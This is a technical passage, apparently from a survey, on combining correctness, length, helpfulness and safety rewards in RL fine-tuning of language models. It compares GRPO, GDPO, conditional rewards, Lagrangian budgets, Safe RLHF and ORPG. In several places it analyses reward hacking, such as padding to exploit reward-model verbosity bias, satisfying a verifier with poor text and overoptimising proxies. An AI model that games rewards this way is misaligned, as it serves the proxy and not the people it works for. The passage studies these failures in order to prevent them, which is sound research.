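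The condition also changes the updates. If no rollout in a group is correct, every reward is zero and length no longer produces an update. In a mixed group, a long correct answer fares much better. Take the group of 16 from the discussion of normalisation, again with equal weights:

| Rollouts | GRPO, unconditional | GRPO, conditional | Separate normalisation, unconditional | Separate normalisation, conditional |
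|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 correct and short | +1.13 | +1.10 | +1.26 | +2.13 |
| 1 correct and long | −0.88 | +0.06 | −2.87 | +0.12 |
| 8 wrong and short | −0.88 | −0.97 | −0.74 | −1.88 |

The long correct answer's advantage under GRPO is only slightly positive here. It would have been negative, even with the condition, if more than half the group had been both correct and short.

### Conditional rewards on mathematics problems

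Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment on the seven-billion-parameter model with a length reward that only correct answers could earn. They trained it with GRPO and with GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. The table gives accuracy, with the share of answers over 4,000 tokens in brackets.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 55.4% (85.6%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
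| MATH | 93.6% (26.0%) | 93.2% (2.7%) | 93.9% (1.4%) |
| AMC | 82.9% (57.2%) | 82.9% (8.6%) | 85.9% (3.8%) |
| Minerva | 49.8% (41.8%) | 53.2% (2.5%) | 53.4% (1.0%) |
| Olympiad | 58.2% (60.6%) | 59.1% (10.3%) | 60.8% (6.2%) |

With GDPO, the condition raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the level before training, and average accuracy on the five benchmarks from 68.9% to 70.3%. Correctness dipped only slightly early in the run and then recovered. However, the share of over-length answers on AIME rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, and some of the accuracy gain may come from the extra length.

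GRPO gained much less from the condition. Its average accuracy was 68.3% with or without it. On AIME, GRPO with the condition reached 53.3% accuracy, and 29.2% of its answers were over the length limit. GRPO with an unconditional length reward at a weight of 0.25 had reached the same accuracy with 4.9% of answers over the limit. In this experiment, a developer using GRPO would have done better to lower the weight than to add the condition. The experiment used one model and apparently one run per setting, and the gap between GDPO and GRPO on AIME amounts to 21 of 480 answers.

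Giving the length reward only to correct answers made its weight easier to use. As Liu and colleagues lowered the weight from 1 to 0.25, the share of over-length answers on MATH and AIME rose steadily under both algorithms, whereas it had changed erratically with the unconditional reward. A likely reason is that groups without a correct answer, in which GRPO cancels the weight, no longer contribute to training. GRPO still cancels the weight when every answer in a group is correct.

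For programming problems, the model received the length reward only if its code passed all the tests. On the CodeContests benchmark, GDPO raised the share of tests passed from 47.3% to 65.8% and cut over-length answers from 83.0% to 14.3%. A further experiment added a reward for code that ran without errors, even if its output was wrong. With this reward, the pass rate fell by 0.2 to 3.3 points on all four benchmarks under GDPO but rose on three of them under GRPO, so it is unclear whether the second easy reward did any harm.

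### Multiplying correctness by a length factor

A developer can get the same effect without a separate length term by multiplying the correctness reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer. A wrong answer scores zero at any length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* introduces a method called GR³ that uses

R · 1 / (1 + α · length / average length in the group)

At α = 0.33, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.75, a correct answer half that length gets 0.86, and one twice that length gets 0.60. Because the factor compares an answer's length with that of other answers to the same prompt, answers to hard problems can be longer without a larger penalty. GR³ raised the AIME 2024 accuracy of the seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 52.4% to 60.1% and cut its average answer from 13,213 to 7,923 tokens. GRPO without a length reward reached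 57.1% with an average of 11,079 tokens.

The same paper compares several ways of penalising length on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. All three penalties in the table apply only to correct answers:

| Method | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no length reward | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| No reward above 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Penalty scaled by the spread of lengths | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
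| GR³ | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

Requiring correctness is evidently not enough. The fixed limit lowered the score on the hard benchmark by 8.5 points, and the penalty scaled by spread, which comes from earlier work by Arora and Zanette, severely lowered the score on the easy one. Answers to easy problems all have nearly the same length, so the standard deviation is tiny and a few extra tokens count as a large excess. The trained model answered a question about rotating a complex number by 90 degrees incorrectly, with only one line of working.

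To choose α, the developer of a GR³ run tries several values in a short calibration phase and picks the largest at which a top-scoring answer of average length gets a negative advantage in at most 0.1% of cases. However small α is, some correct answers can still get a negative advantage. When nearly the whole group is correct, the advantages must still average zero, so the longer correct answers end up below zero. GR³ discards groups in which every answer earns the maximum score.

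Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, also multiply, but with a budget b equal to the median length of the correct rollouts. A correct answer of length n earns

min(1, cos(πn / 2b) + λ) if n < b, and 0 otherwise

After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on mathematics alone, its answers were 46% shorter and its accuracy went from 82.82% to 82.80%, averaged over five benchmarks that included programming and science.

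The formula is harsher than the smooth cosine suggests. At the paper's setting of λ = 0.8, a correct answer earns the full reward up to 87% of the budget, 0.8 just below the budget, and nothing at or above it. At least half of the correct answers therefore score the same as wrong ones. If a group has only one correct answer, its length is the median and therefore the budget, so it fails the test n < b and earns zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. For a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, this happens in about 60% of the groups of ten that contain a correct answer. Counting an answer of exactly median length as within budget would fix that case.

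The budget also shrinks as the answers get shorter, with no natural stopping point. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was 84.6% at step 16, close to the original 85.2%, but dropped sharply after step 20. Zheng and colleagues therefore stop training early, and a developer who uses the method needs to check accuracy on hard problems frequently.

Multiplying the rewards gave 82.8% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for adding them. This comparison provides little evidence about conditional rewards, because the added length reward also went only to correct answers. Changing λ shifted accuracy by a similar amount.

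### Comparing only correct answers

All the methods so far change the reward but still use GRPO or GDPO to calculate the advantage, so a long correct answer can still get a negative advantage. In *DRPO*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) regard this as the main reason length penalties reduce accuracy. In their example, three of six answers are correct, and the rewards after a length penalty are 0.73, 0.60, 0.20, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.255, so the penalty changes the third correct answer's advantage from +1 to about −0.2.

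DRPO avoids this by comparing the lengths of correct answers only with one another. Training raises the log-probability of each correct answer with a weight of

e^(r/λ) / (average of e^(r/λ) over the correct answers), with r = 1 − length / maximum length

and lowers that of wrong answers regardless of length. In the example, the correct answers have 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens. With a maximum of 8,000 and λ = 0.1, their weights are 1.85, 0.99 and 0.15. The longest gets a weak push, but never a negative one.

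Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, DRPO shortened a seven-billion-parameter model's answers from 3,053 to 1,502 tokens and reduced performance by 2.6%, compared with the same method without a length reward. Against the same baseline, a conventional length penalty shortened answers by 38% and reduced performance by 7.1%. Losses grew with problem difficulty for every method that Li and colleagues tested. On the easy problems in GSM8K, DRPO shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers by 77% with a 1.1% loss.

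The method assumes that any correct answer should get some reinforcement. This is reasonable when long reasoning is merely inefficient, but less so when a policy guesses the right answer after pages of incoherent reasoning.

### Filtering rollouts and penalising the longest

Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025), in *Sample More to Think Less*, leave the reward alone and choose which rollouts the policy learns from. Their method, GFPO, samples G rollouts, keeps the k shortest and computes

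A_i = (R_i − mean of the kept rewards) / (standard deviation of the kept rewards)

for those k. The others get an advantage of zero. The filter ignores correctness, but a short wrong answer still gains nothing over a short correct one, because the rewards decide the ranking within the kept set.

GFPO relies on the policy already producing some short correct answers and on the developer sampling enough rollouts to find them. Keeping 6 of 8 rollouts barely changed length, but keeping 4 of 24 removed 46% of the length growth that GRPO had caused on AIME 2025 and 71% on Omni-MATH, another set of competition problems. If the only correct answers to a problem are long, the filter discards them all. To reduce this risk, one variant keeps 8 of 16 rollouts on hard problems and only 4 on easy ones.

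Shrivastava and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. But on AIME 2025, every version of GFPO scored 1.6 to 3.9 points below GRPO's 72.4%, and a significance test on only 30 problems can easily miss a loss of that size. Averaged over all five benchmarks, the version that kept 4 of 24 responses scored 72.3%, about the same as GRPO's 72.1%.

A developer who mainly worries about extremely long answers can penalise only those. Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, sort the rewards of k rollouts from lowest to highest and maximise the expected value of

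α₁R₍₁₎ + α₂R₍₂₎ + … + α_kR₍k₎

where the weights α determine which ranks matter. In their length experiment, with groups of four, the two best rollouts counted for correctness and the two longest paid a penalty of 0.4 times their length as a share of the 3,072-token maximum. The policy solved almost as many problems as one trained without a penalty, and its very long answers disappeared.

For comparison, they trained a policy with GRPO and subtracted a penalty of 0.2 times relative length from every rollout's correctness reward. The policy collapsed to very short outputs and performed poorly. Shortening an answer could reduce its penalty by at most 0.2, so the collapse could raise the expected total reward only on problems where it lowered accuracy by less than 20 points. On problems with no correct rollout, however, GRPO scales even small differences in the penalty up to full-sized advantages,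 which may have started the collapse.

OrderGrad's penalty applies whether or not an answer is correct. It relies on wrong answers tending to be the longest, so it would also penalize correct answers on problems that need long solutions. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the targeted penalty, because OrderGrad also changes the correctness objective and does not divide by the standard deviation.

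### Where the condition fails

A conditional reward keeps the policy from being trained on length alone when no response is correct, but it does not help the policy find a correct one. Groups without a correct response now contribute no reward signal, so the developer still needs partial credit, easier problems or more rollouts. The condition also applies to each response separately and sets no minimum for average accuracy, which would require an explicit constraint.

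The check becomes more important, because a response that passes it now earns both rewards. Suppose it accepts 20% of wrong answers, as happens when a policy guesses on multiple-choice questions with five options. On the hard problem, long answers then pass 44% of the time and short ones 28%. The break-even weight falls from 2 to 0.57, so at w = 1 the policy gets more reward from short guesses. If the check instead rejects a fixed share of correct answers of every length, the ratio of the two pass rates and the break-even weight stay the same, though training gets a weaker signal. A check that rejects short answers more often, perhaps because it looks for a final answer in a particular format, would shift the balance towards long ones.

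Developers should read a sample of the short answers that pass the check. The condition protects only what the check measures, so checking final answers doesn't prevent explanations from getting worse.

### Conditions for open-ended chat

In chat, the test of whether the hard objective is met has to use scores from a reward model or an LLM judge, and these graded scores have no natural cutoff for success.

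The simplest substitute is a fixed threshold, but in the chat experiments with GR³, every threshold tested led to lower scores than plain GRPO and to answers shorter than the original model's. The paper attributes these results to the abrupt change in reward at the threshold. A single threshold also suits reward-model scores poorly because they are not comparable between prompts.

A threshold for each prompt avoids that difficulty. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company training its own chat model to follow instructions that a program can verify. The model learned to satisfy the verifier with poor text, so the developers added a penalty for responses that a reward model scored below a baseline for the same prompt. They tried basing the baseline on reference answers, the current model's answers and a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model's worked best.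 The verifiable reward was the easy objective here, and the reward model's score was used to maintain quality, which is the reverse of the situation in mathematics.

Other developers compare rollouts within the group. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gave a bonus to the shortest responses whose quality scores were above a chosen percentile of the group. It had separate bonuses for the reasoning and the final answer, because most of the growth in length had come from the reasoning, which the judge did not receive. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the method. It also includes a length adjustment that applies to every response, regardless of quality.

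GR³ needs no threshold in chat, since multiplying the reward by the length factor gives better answers a larger incentive to be short. Its developers first subtracted the score of a reference answer from each response's score and mapped the difference to a number between 0 and 1. Without this mapping, longer answers with negative scores would be rewarded, because their smaller length factor would bring those scores closer to zero. With Qwen3-8B, GR³ raised the Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 92.8, while average length went from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. Plain GRPO reached 90.6 with an average of 2,343 tokens.

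The α in that experiment was only 0.00133, so a response twice the average length lost about 0.13% of its reward relative to an average one. Such a small penalty can matter because chat responses to the same prompt often have very similar scores, and GRPO magnifies the small differences between them. For the same reason, it is easy to make the penalty too strong. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, applied GR³ to stored groups of responses and counted how often it changed the sign of an advantage. This happened to 11.73% of advantages with graded scores, but only 0.30% when they converted the same scores to pass or fail.

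Their own method, QGLAS, computes the advantages from quality alone and then adds a bonus:

new advantage = A + λh

The factor h lies between 0 and 1. It is above zero only for responses that already have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average of such responses. A response must therefore be better than the group's average to get the length bonus, and length can never reverse the direction of an update. The bonus strength λ grows when the good responses have similar scores and shrinks when their quality clearly differs.

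Weng and colleagues compared the methods at settings where responses were about 32% shorter than with training on quality alone. The scores are averages over three benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.5 | 43.0 |
| Quality reward only | 32.0 | 60.3 |
| GR³ | 29.2 | 55.1 |
| NVIDIA's method | 29.1 | 54.8 |
| QGLAS | 32.3 | 60.0 |

QGLAS kept nearly all of the quality gain, while the other two kept 68% to 76%. GR³ did worse here than in its own paper, perhaps because these models also wrote out their reasoning and the comparison required a much stronger penalty.

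However, being better than average is a weak condition. If all 16 responses to a prompt are poor, some of them still have positive advantages, and the shorter of these get a bonus. If the reward model has verbosity bias, padding also helps a response qualify for the bonus, so a developer should run the paired length test on the reward model before using it as a condition.

The averages in the table also hide a drop in instruction following. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 53.0 to 40.1 after training on the quality reward alone, and to 39.0 with QGLAS. Its creative writing score rose from 47.5 to about 80 in both cases. The reward model apparently gives too little weight to following instructions, and QGLAS passed on this fault because it preserved the reward model's quality assessments almost perfectly.

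## Setting limits and priorities between objectives

A conditional reward stops short wrong answers from earning anything, but it still pays a fixed price for brevity, however short the answers have become. Developers often have a limit in mind instead. They want the highest accuracy that fits a computing budget, and savings beyond that budget are worth little to them. The constrained form of the problem states this directly:

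maximise average correctness, subject to average length ≤ B

Here B is the budget in tokens. The usual way to solve it is to turn the limit into a price that training adjusts, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. The policy maximises the average of

r − λ(L/B − 1)

where r is the correctness reward and L the length of the response. After each batch, the algorithm changes the multiplier by a step size η times the excess length:

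λ ← max(0, λ + η · (mean length − B))

The multiplier λ rises while the policy is over budget, so a policy that stays over budget faces a growing penalty and cannot be the solution. If the policy stays under budget, λ falls to zero and the reward depends only on correctness.

Suppose the budget is 4,000 tokens, the step size is 0.0001 per token and λ starts at zero:

| Update | Mean length | Change in λ | λ afterwards |
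|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3,500 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3,500 | −0.05 | 0 |

After the first update, a response of 8,000 tokens loses 0.10 points, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. After the third, the policy trains on correctness alone. If longer answers would still raise accuracy, the mean length rises above 4,000 tokens again and λ becomes positive again. λ can settle only where the accuracy gained from extra tokens equals the penalty for them. For example, if another 400 tokens would raise accuracy by two percentage points, λ would settle at 0.02 / 0.1, or 0.2.

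The multiplier can also oscillate. At the second update, the answers are already 500 tokens under budget, but λ is still 0.05 and keeps pushing them down. Because λ adds up past excesses, it peaks when the mean length falls to the budget, and by then the policy may be shortening its answers quickly. Later, the answers may grow well past the budget before λ is large enough to stop them. A smaller step size damps these swings but leaves the policy over budget for longer at the start.

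Some oscillation arises because the best policy under a length limit can be a mixture of long and short answers. Suppose the policy solves a hard problem 30% of the time with a 6,000-token answer and 10% of the time with a 2,000-token one. If the average length is limited to 4,000 tokens, the best policy gives each answer half the time and is correct 20% of the time. But as with a fixed weight, the best policy for a given λ is all long answers below 0.20 and all short ones above it. The multiplier may therefore keep crossing 0.20, with the right mixture appearing only as an average over many steps. The limit still identifies the mixture the developer wants, which no fixed weight does.

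### A limit on harm

Two papers from October 2023 brought this method to RLHF. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) maximised helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. This discourages the model from refusing every request, because a refusal satisfies the limit but earns little reward for helpfulness.

Annotators ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. They also labelled each response as safe or unsafe. Dai and colleagues trained a cost model, which scores harm, on both the rankings and the labels, so that positive scores mean harmful and negative scores mean safe. Setting a limit requires a meaningful zero like this, which an ordinary reward model lacks. The constraint is that the average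 cost plus an adjustable margin must not exceed zero.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that take images, describes a similar training procedure. It divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, which keeps updates from growing with the multiplier, and updates λ by

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (average cost plus margin)

where α is the step size. This keeps λ positive but makes it slow to react when small. For the same violation, a multiplier of 0.1 rises about a hundred times more slowly than a multiplier of 1.

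Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds. According to their annotators, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, while helpfulness also improved. By the third round, the model was safe enough that training mostly maintained its harmlessness rather than increasing it. The multiplier does not account for all of this improvement, because each round also brought new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers.

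A comparison with fixed weights better isolates the effect of the multiplier. The team tried seven weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 judge the results. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. Seven values cover that range only coarsely, so a well-tuned fixed weight might have come closer.

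A limit on average cost also allows individual responses to far exceed it. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 average zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues separately that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet even its average limit. The paper's own method requires that limit to hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which addresses rare but severe harm more directly by constraining the whole distribution of costs.

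### Limits on the reward models themselves

A reward model's score tracks text quality only up to a point, after which higher scores go with worse text. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call this the proxy point and use limits to train the policy to reach it without going past it.

Researchers trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for similarity to a reference reply and another for matching its intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures as a proxy for true quality. As each reward rose, this quality score first rose and then fell. Because the rewards were correlated, the best values for the two together differed from the best values for each alone, so a developer cannot set each limit separately.

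In their most successful version, the policy stayed as close as possible to the starting model while each reward had to equal its proxy point. An equality constraint lets the multiplier become negative, so training lowers a reward that has risen too far. A second version required each reward only to reach its proxy point and did almost as well, though one reward still rose past it. Both versions beat PPO with fixed weights. A third version maximised the sum of the rewards while keeping each below its limit, but it did worse, probably because training was less stable.

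Moskovitz and colleagues confined the multipliers to a fixed range and updated them with little momentum, because the multipliers otherwise stayed high for too long after the policy had met a constraint. They also note that the theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies over training, not for the final policy.

Setting limits 10% above or below the proxy points gave worse results, so the method depends on finding those points accurately. Finding them took ten training runs and repeated access to the quality score. A search that adjusted the limits during a single, longer run also worked well, but the small range of useful limits made the search easier. The evidence comes from one small model and automatic measures.

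When a reward model has a verbosity bias, such a limit caps how much reward the policy can gain by padding. The policy could still reach the limit by padding its responses instead of improving their content.

### Token budgets for reasoning models

Newer methods apply the multiplier to length in mathematics. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, and Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, both update λ from the mean length, as in the example above, but change the penalty to

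λ · max(0, L/B − 1)

The one-sided penalty is zero for any answer within the budget, so making such an answer shorter earns no extra reward. In the LACONIC experiments, a model trained with the original linear penalty collapsed early to extremely short outputs. It later recovered, but ended with 47.4% accuracy and an average of 3,281 tokens, compared with 48.3% and 2,119 tokens for the one-sided penalty.

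LACONIC also caps the multiplier at B / (L_max − B), where B is the length budget and L_max is the maximum response length. Below this cap, a correct answer of any length always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. With a budget of 4,000 tokens and a maximum of 8,000, the cap is 1. With a maximum of 32,000, it is only 0.14, which may be too low to enforce the budget.

The next table shows results for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model. All training runs cut responses off at about 4,000 tokens, while the tests allowed 32,000.

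| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average accuracy, four benchmarks | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO, no length penalty | 29.6% | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| LACONIC, budget 2,000 | 34.8% | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| LACONIC, budget 1,750 | 31.2% | 49.1% | 2,410 |
| LACONIC, budget 1,500 | 29.6% | 48.3% | 2,119 |
| LACONIC, budget 1,000 | 28.1% | 47.1% | 1,643 |

Each reduction in the budget shortened the answers without further tuning, so the budget works as a control. The method does not remove the trade-off between length and accuracy, because accuracy fell too. The answers exceed the budgets because each budget applies to the average length over the training problems, and the policy can use more tokens on harder ones. With the 2,000-token budget, answers on AIME averaged 3,976 tokens.

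In the GRPO row, the response limit alone shortened answers by a third and lowered the AIME score by nine points. The earlier GDPO experiments did not test a response limit without a length reward. Although they used a different model and limit, the GRPO result supports the suspicion that truncation caused some of the loss in those experiments.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the one-sided penalty in LACONIC reduces expected correctness by at most B / L_max. With a budget B of 2,000 tokens and a maximum length L_max of about 4,000, this bound allows a loss of nearly 50 percentage points, so the measured results are much more informative.

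LEASH compares its adaptive multiplier with a fixed one. With a target of 4,000 tokens, the adaptive multiplier raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 33.1% to 33.9% and cut its answers from 15,727 to 5,873 tokens. A fixed λ of 0.1 gave 31.5% and 6,635 tokens. For a four-billion-parameter model, the adaptive multiplier was again better on both measures with a target of 12,000, but the two gave almost identical results with a target of 8,000 (70.1% and 69.9%, with about 12,000 tokens each). The team tried only one fixed value per setting, so a better fixed value might have matched the adaptive multiplier in the other settings.

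During the 4,000-token run, λ peaked around step 150 and was close to zero by step 450, but the mean length on the training problems settled near 2,000 tokens, half the target. GRPO-style normalisation may explain this, because it cancels λ when every rollout in a group is correct and some exceed the target. In such groups, lowering λ does not weaken the pressure to shorten answers, which ends only when λ reaches exactly zero or every answer fits the target. The same happens in LACONIC, where it also affects groups with only wrong answers.

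LEASH avoids that second case by clipping all rewards to between −1 and 1. A wrong answer already earns the minimum of −1, so the length penalty in effect applies only to correct answers.

A developer who cares most about accuracy may prefer to set the limit on accuracy. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) minimises the length budget subject to a minimum expected reward on each question. The budget shrinks while the policy meets the minimum, and the multiplier on accuracy rises while it does not. This protects answers to hard problems from being cut short, but if the policy can never reach the minimum on a problem, there is no pressure to shorten its failed attempts.

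### Rewards that level off

A limit can also be part of the reward's shape. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace each reward-model score r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. In the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a person prefers the response to the reference. If "good" means better than the reference, u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so the sum of several transformed rewards gives the probability that the response is good on every count, provided the judgements are independent for a given response.

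Suppose two responses have these probabilities of beating the reference:

| | Helpful | Harmless | Sum of raw scores | Sum of transformed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 | −0.11 − 0.11 = −0.21 |
| Response 2 | 0.45 | 0.99 | −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 | −0.80 − 0.01 = −0.81 |

The raw sums are equal because the second response's very high harmlessness makes up for its mediocre helpfulness. The transformed sum is higher for the first response, which has a 0.81 probability of being good on both counts, compared with 0.45 for the second. With a KL coefficient of 1, training on the transformed sum multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by about 1.8, while training on the raw sum leaves them unchanged.

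The slope of the transform is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), which is close to 1 far below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and close to 0 far above it. This reduces the value of padding for responses that are already good. Suppose padding adds half a point to the raw score. The transformed score rises by only 0.05 for a response two points above the reference, but by 0.43 for a response two points below it, so a poor response still gains nearly the full half point from padding.

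The reference level sets how much priority each objective gets, as weights do in an ordinary sum. An objective with a lower reference levels off sooner, which leaves more influence to the others. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues took the reference from variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used an estimated percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, the 85th when training on helpfulness alone and the 75th when combining it with harmlessness. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt hurt performance, because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

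One experiment compared a sum of transformed rewards with the best of nine weighted sums, using PPO to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Training on the transformed sum produced more responses that beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. In training with one reward at a time, transforming the reward also reduced the use of two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. The judge in the two-reward test was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it could have shared biases with the training rewards.

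The transform suits learned scores better than right-or-wrong rewards, which are not on the Bradley-Terry scale. GRPO could also undo part of the transform's effect, because GRPO's rescaling magnifies the small remaining differences between rollouts that score far above the reference.

### Giving one objective priority

A developer may know which objective matters more without being able to name a budget or a reference level. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, build this order into the update itself. Their method computes a separate gradient for each objective, the direction in which to change the network's parameters to raise that objective fastest. If the primary gradient g_p and the secondary gradient g_a point in partly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, and the method replaces g_a with

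g_a − (g_p · g_a / ‖g_p‖²) g_p

This projection removes the part of the secondary gradient that opposes the primary one. In a network with only two parameters, let the correctness gradient be (2, 0) and the length gradient (−3, 3). Their dot product is −6 and ‖g_p‖² is 4, so the length gradient becomes

(−3, 3) + 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 3)

The sum of the original gradients is (−1, 3), which would lower correctness. After the projection, the sum is (2, 3), which raises correctness as fast as the correctness gradient alone and still makes progress on length.

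The protection holds only for very small steps, and only before the optimiser rescales the update. It also depends on how accurately the correctness gradient is estimated, and that estimate is noisy when correct answers are rare. When the two gradients agree, ORPG instead somewhat reduces the influence of the larger one. ORPG has to compute a separate gradient for each objective and store the results in memory.

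Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps with rewards for correctness and for staying within 4,000 tokens. They tested it on five mathematics benchmarks with up to 8,192 tokens per answer, and measured accuracy at the two lower limits by truncating the same answers. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Accuracy at 2,048 tokens | Accuracy at 4,096 | Accuracy at 8,192 | Average tokens at 8,192 |
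|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.8% | 53.7% | 65.5% | 3,165 |
| GRPO | 51.1% | 60.4% | 60.7% | 1,568 |
| GDPO | 51.9% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 1,392 |
| ORPG | 47.0% | 59.0% | 66.7% | 2,554 |

At the highest token limit, ORPG was about six points more accurate than GRPO and seven points more accurate than GDPO, but its answers were 63% and 83% longer, respectively. ORPG shortened the original answers by 19%, while the other two cut them by at least half. On AIME 2024, ORPG reached 56.4% with an average of 4,613 tokens, above the 4,000-token threshold, while GRPO reached 42.2% with 2,541. At a limit of 2,048 tokens, both GRPO and GDPO were more accurate than ORPG, and at 4,096, GRPO was slightly more accurate.

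ORPG's result is better for a developer who puts accuracy first and can accept longer answers. The comparison does not show that ORPG is more accurate with the same number of tokens. Testing that would require comparing models with similar answer lengths, for example by training GRPO with a lower weight on length.

The source of the gain is also unclear. ORPG compared the lengths of correct answers only with one another, so wrong answers earned nothing for being short. GRPO and GDPO had no such condition. Fang and colleagues also tested ORPG with its special rules for combining gradients removed, while keeping this treatment of length:

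| Version of ORPG | Accuracy at 8,192 tokens | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66.7% | 2,554 |
| Projection only | 66.2% | 2,448 |
| Rule for agreeing gradients only | 65.5% | 2,457 |
| Plain sum of the two gradients | 66.0% | 2,400 |

The plain sum accounts for about nine tenths of ORPG's lead over GRPO. Adding only the projection raised accuracy by 0.1 points, less than the variation between runs. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from how ORPG calculates the length advantage. A test against GRPO and GDPO with a conditional length reward would help settle this.

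In a second experiment, on helpfulness and safety, ORPG scored higher than the other methods on both. The same reward models supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so some of the gain could be reward hacking. The projection was again rarely needed, because with a plain sum the two gradients never conflicted in 100 steps.

### What the designer has to specify

| Method | What the designer chooses | What happens once the target is met |
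|---|---|---|
| Token budget with a multiplier | Average length, step size, cap on the multiplier | The penalty falls towards zero |
| Minimum accuracy with a multiplier | Lowest acceptable accuracy | Answers get shorter until accuracy reaches the minimum |
| Safe RLHF | Which responses count as harmful, and the acceptable average cost | Training concentrates on helpfulness |
| Constrained RLHF | A target score for each reward model | Training holds the scores at their targets |
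| Log-sigmoid transform | A reference level for each reward and prompt | Further gains count for little |
| ORPG | Which objective comes first | The rewards keep their full effect |

A token budget is the easiest limit to justify, because it can be based on the cost or delay that users will accept. A minimum accuracy is also easy to state, and the starting model's accuracy is a natural choice. Target scores for reward models are much harder to set, because they require a trusted measure of quality. Percentiles of the starting model's scores are a practical substitute, although even a high percentile is a low standard if the starting model is poor.

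Objectives can be ranked by priority without using numbers, but the ranking doesn't specify how much accuracy is enough or how long an answer may be. ORPG still depended on a 4,000-token threshold in its length reward.

Multipliers also make a bad target visible during training, whereas a badly chosen fixed weight gives no comparable warning. If λ stays at its cap while the answers remain too long, the policy cannot meet the length budget even with the largest penalty weight the developer allowed. The developer then has to raise the budget or accept a greater loss of accuracy.

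## Checking the trained model for neglected objectives

With fixed weights, the developer has no multiplier to watch, and the total reward can be misleading. If the length reward rises from 0.40 to 0.98 while the correctness reward falls from 0.50 to 0.44, the total rises from 0.90 to 1.42, and a developer who plots only the total would think the run was successful.

### Curves to plot during training

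Each reward therefore needs its own curve. The curves indicate neglect when the easy reward is close to its maximum, the hard reward is flat or falling, and the total is higher than at the start and may still be rising. A brief early dip in the hard reward is a weaker sign of neglect than a late decline, such as the one under GRPO in the GDPO experiments, because correctness often recovers once the length reward is close to its maximum. A developer who keeps regular checkpoints can go back to the one with the highest hard reward.

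If the length reward is conditional on a correct answer, its average can't exceed the accuracy, so it may look far from its maximum even when every answer is already short. The developer should plot the share of short answers as well as the length reward.

Average length can hide a problem in a few responses. In a batch of 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, eight responses that grow from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens raise the average length by only about four tokens and leave the average length reward at 0.999. Liu and colleagues therefore also recorded the longest response in each batch. Under GRPO, this maximum rose sharply around the time of the late decline in correctness, although the average length reward stayed nearly perfect, while under GDPO the maximum kept falling. Because the maximum depends on a single response, it is useful to record the 99th percentile as well.

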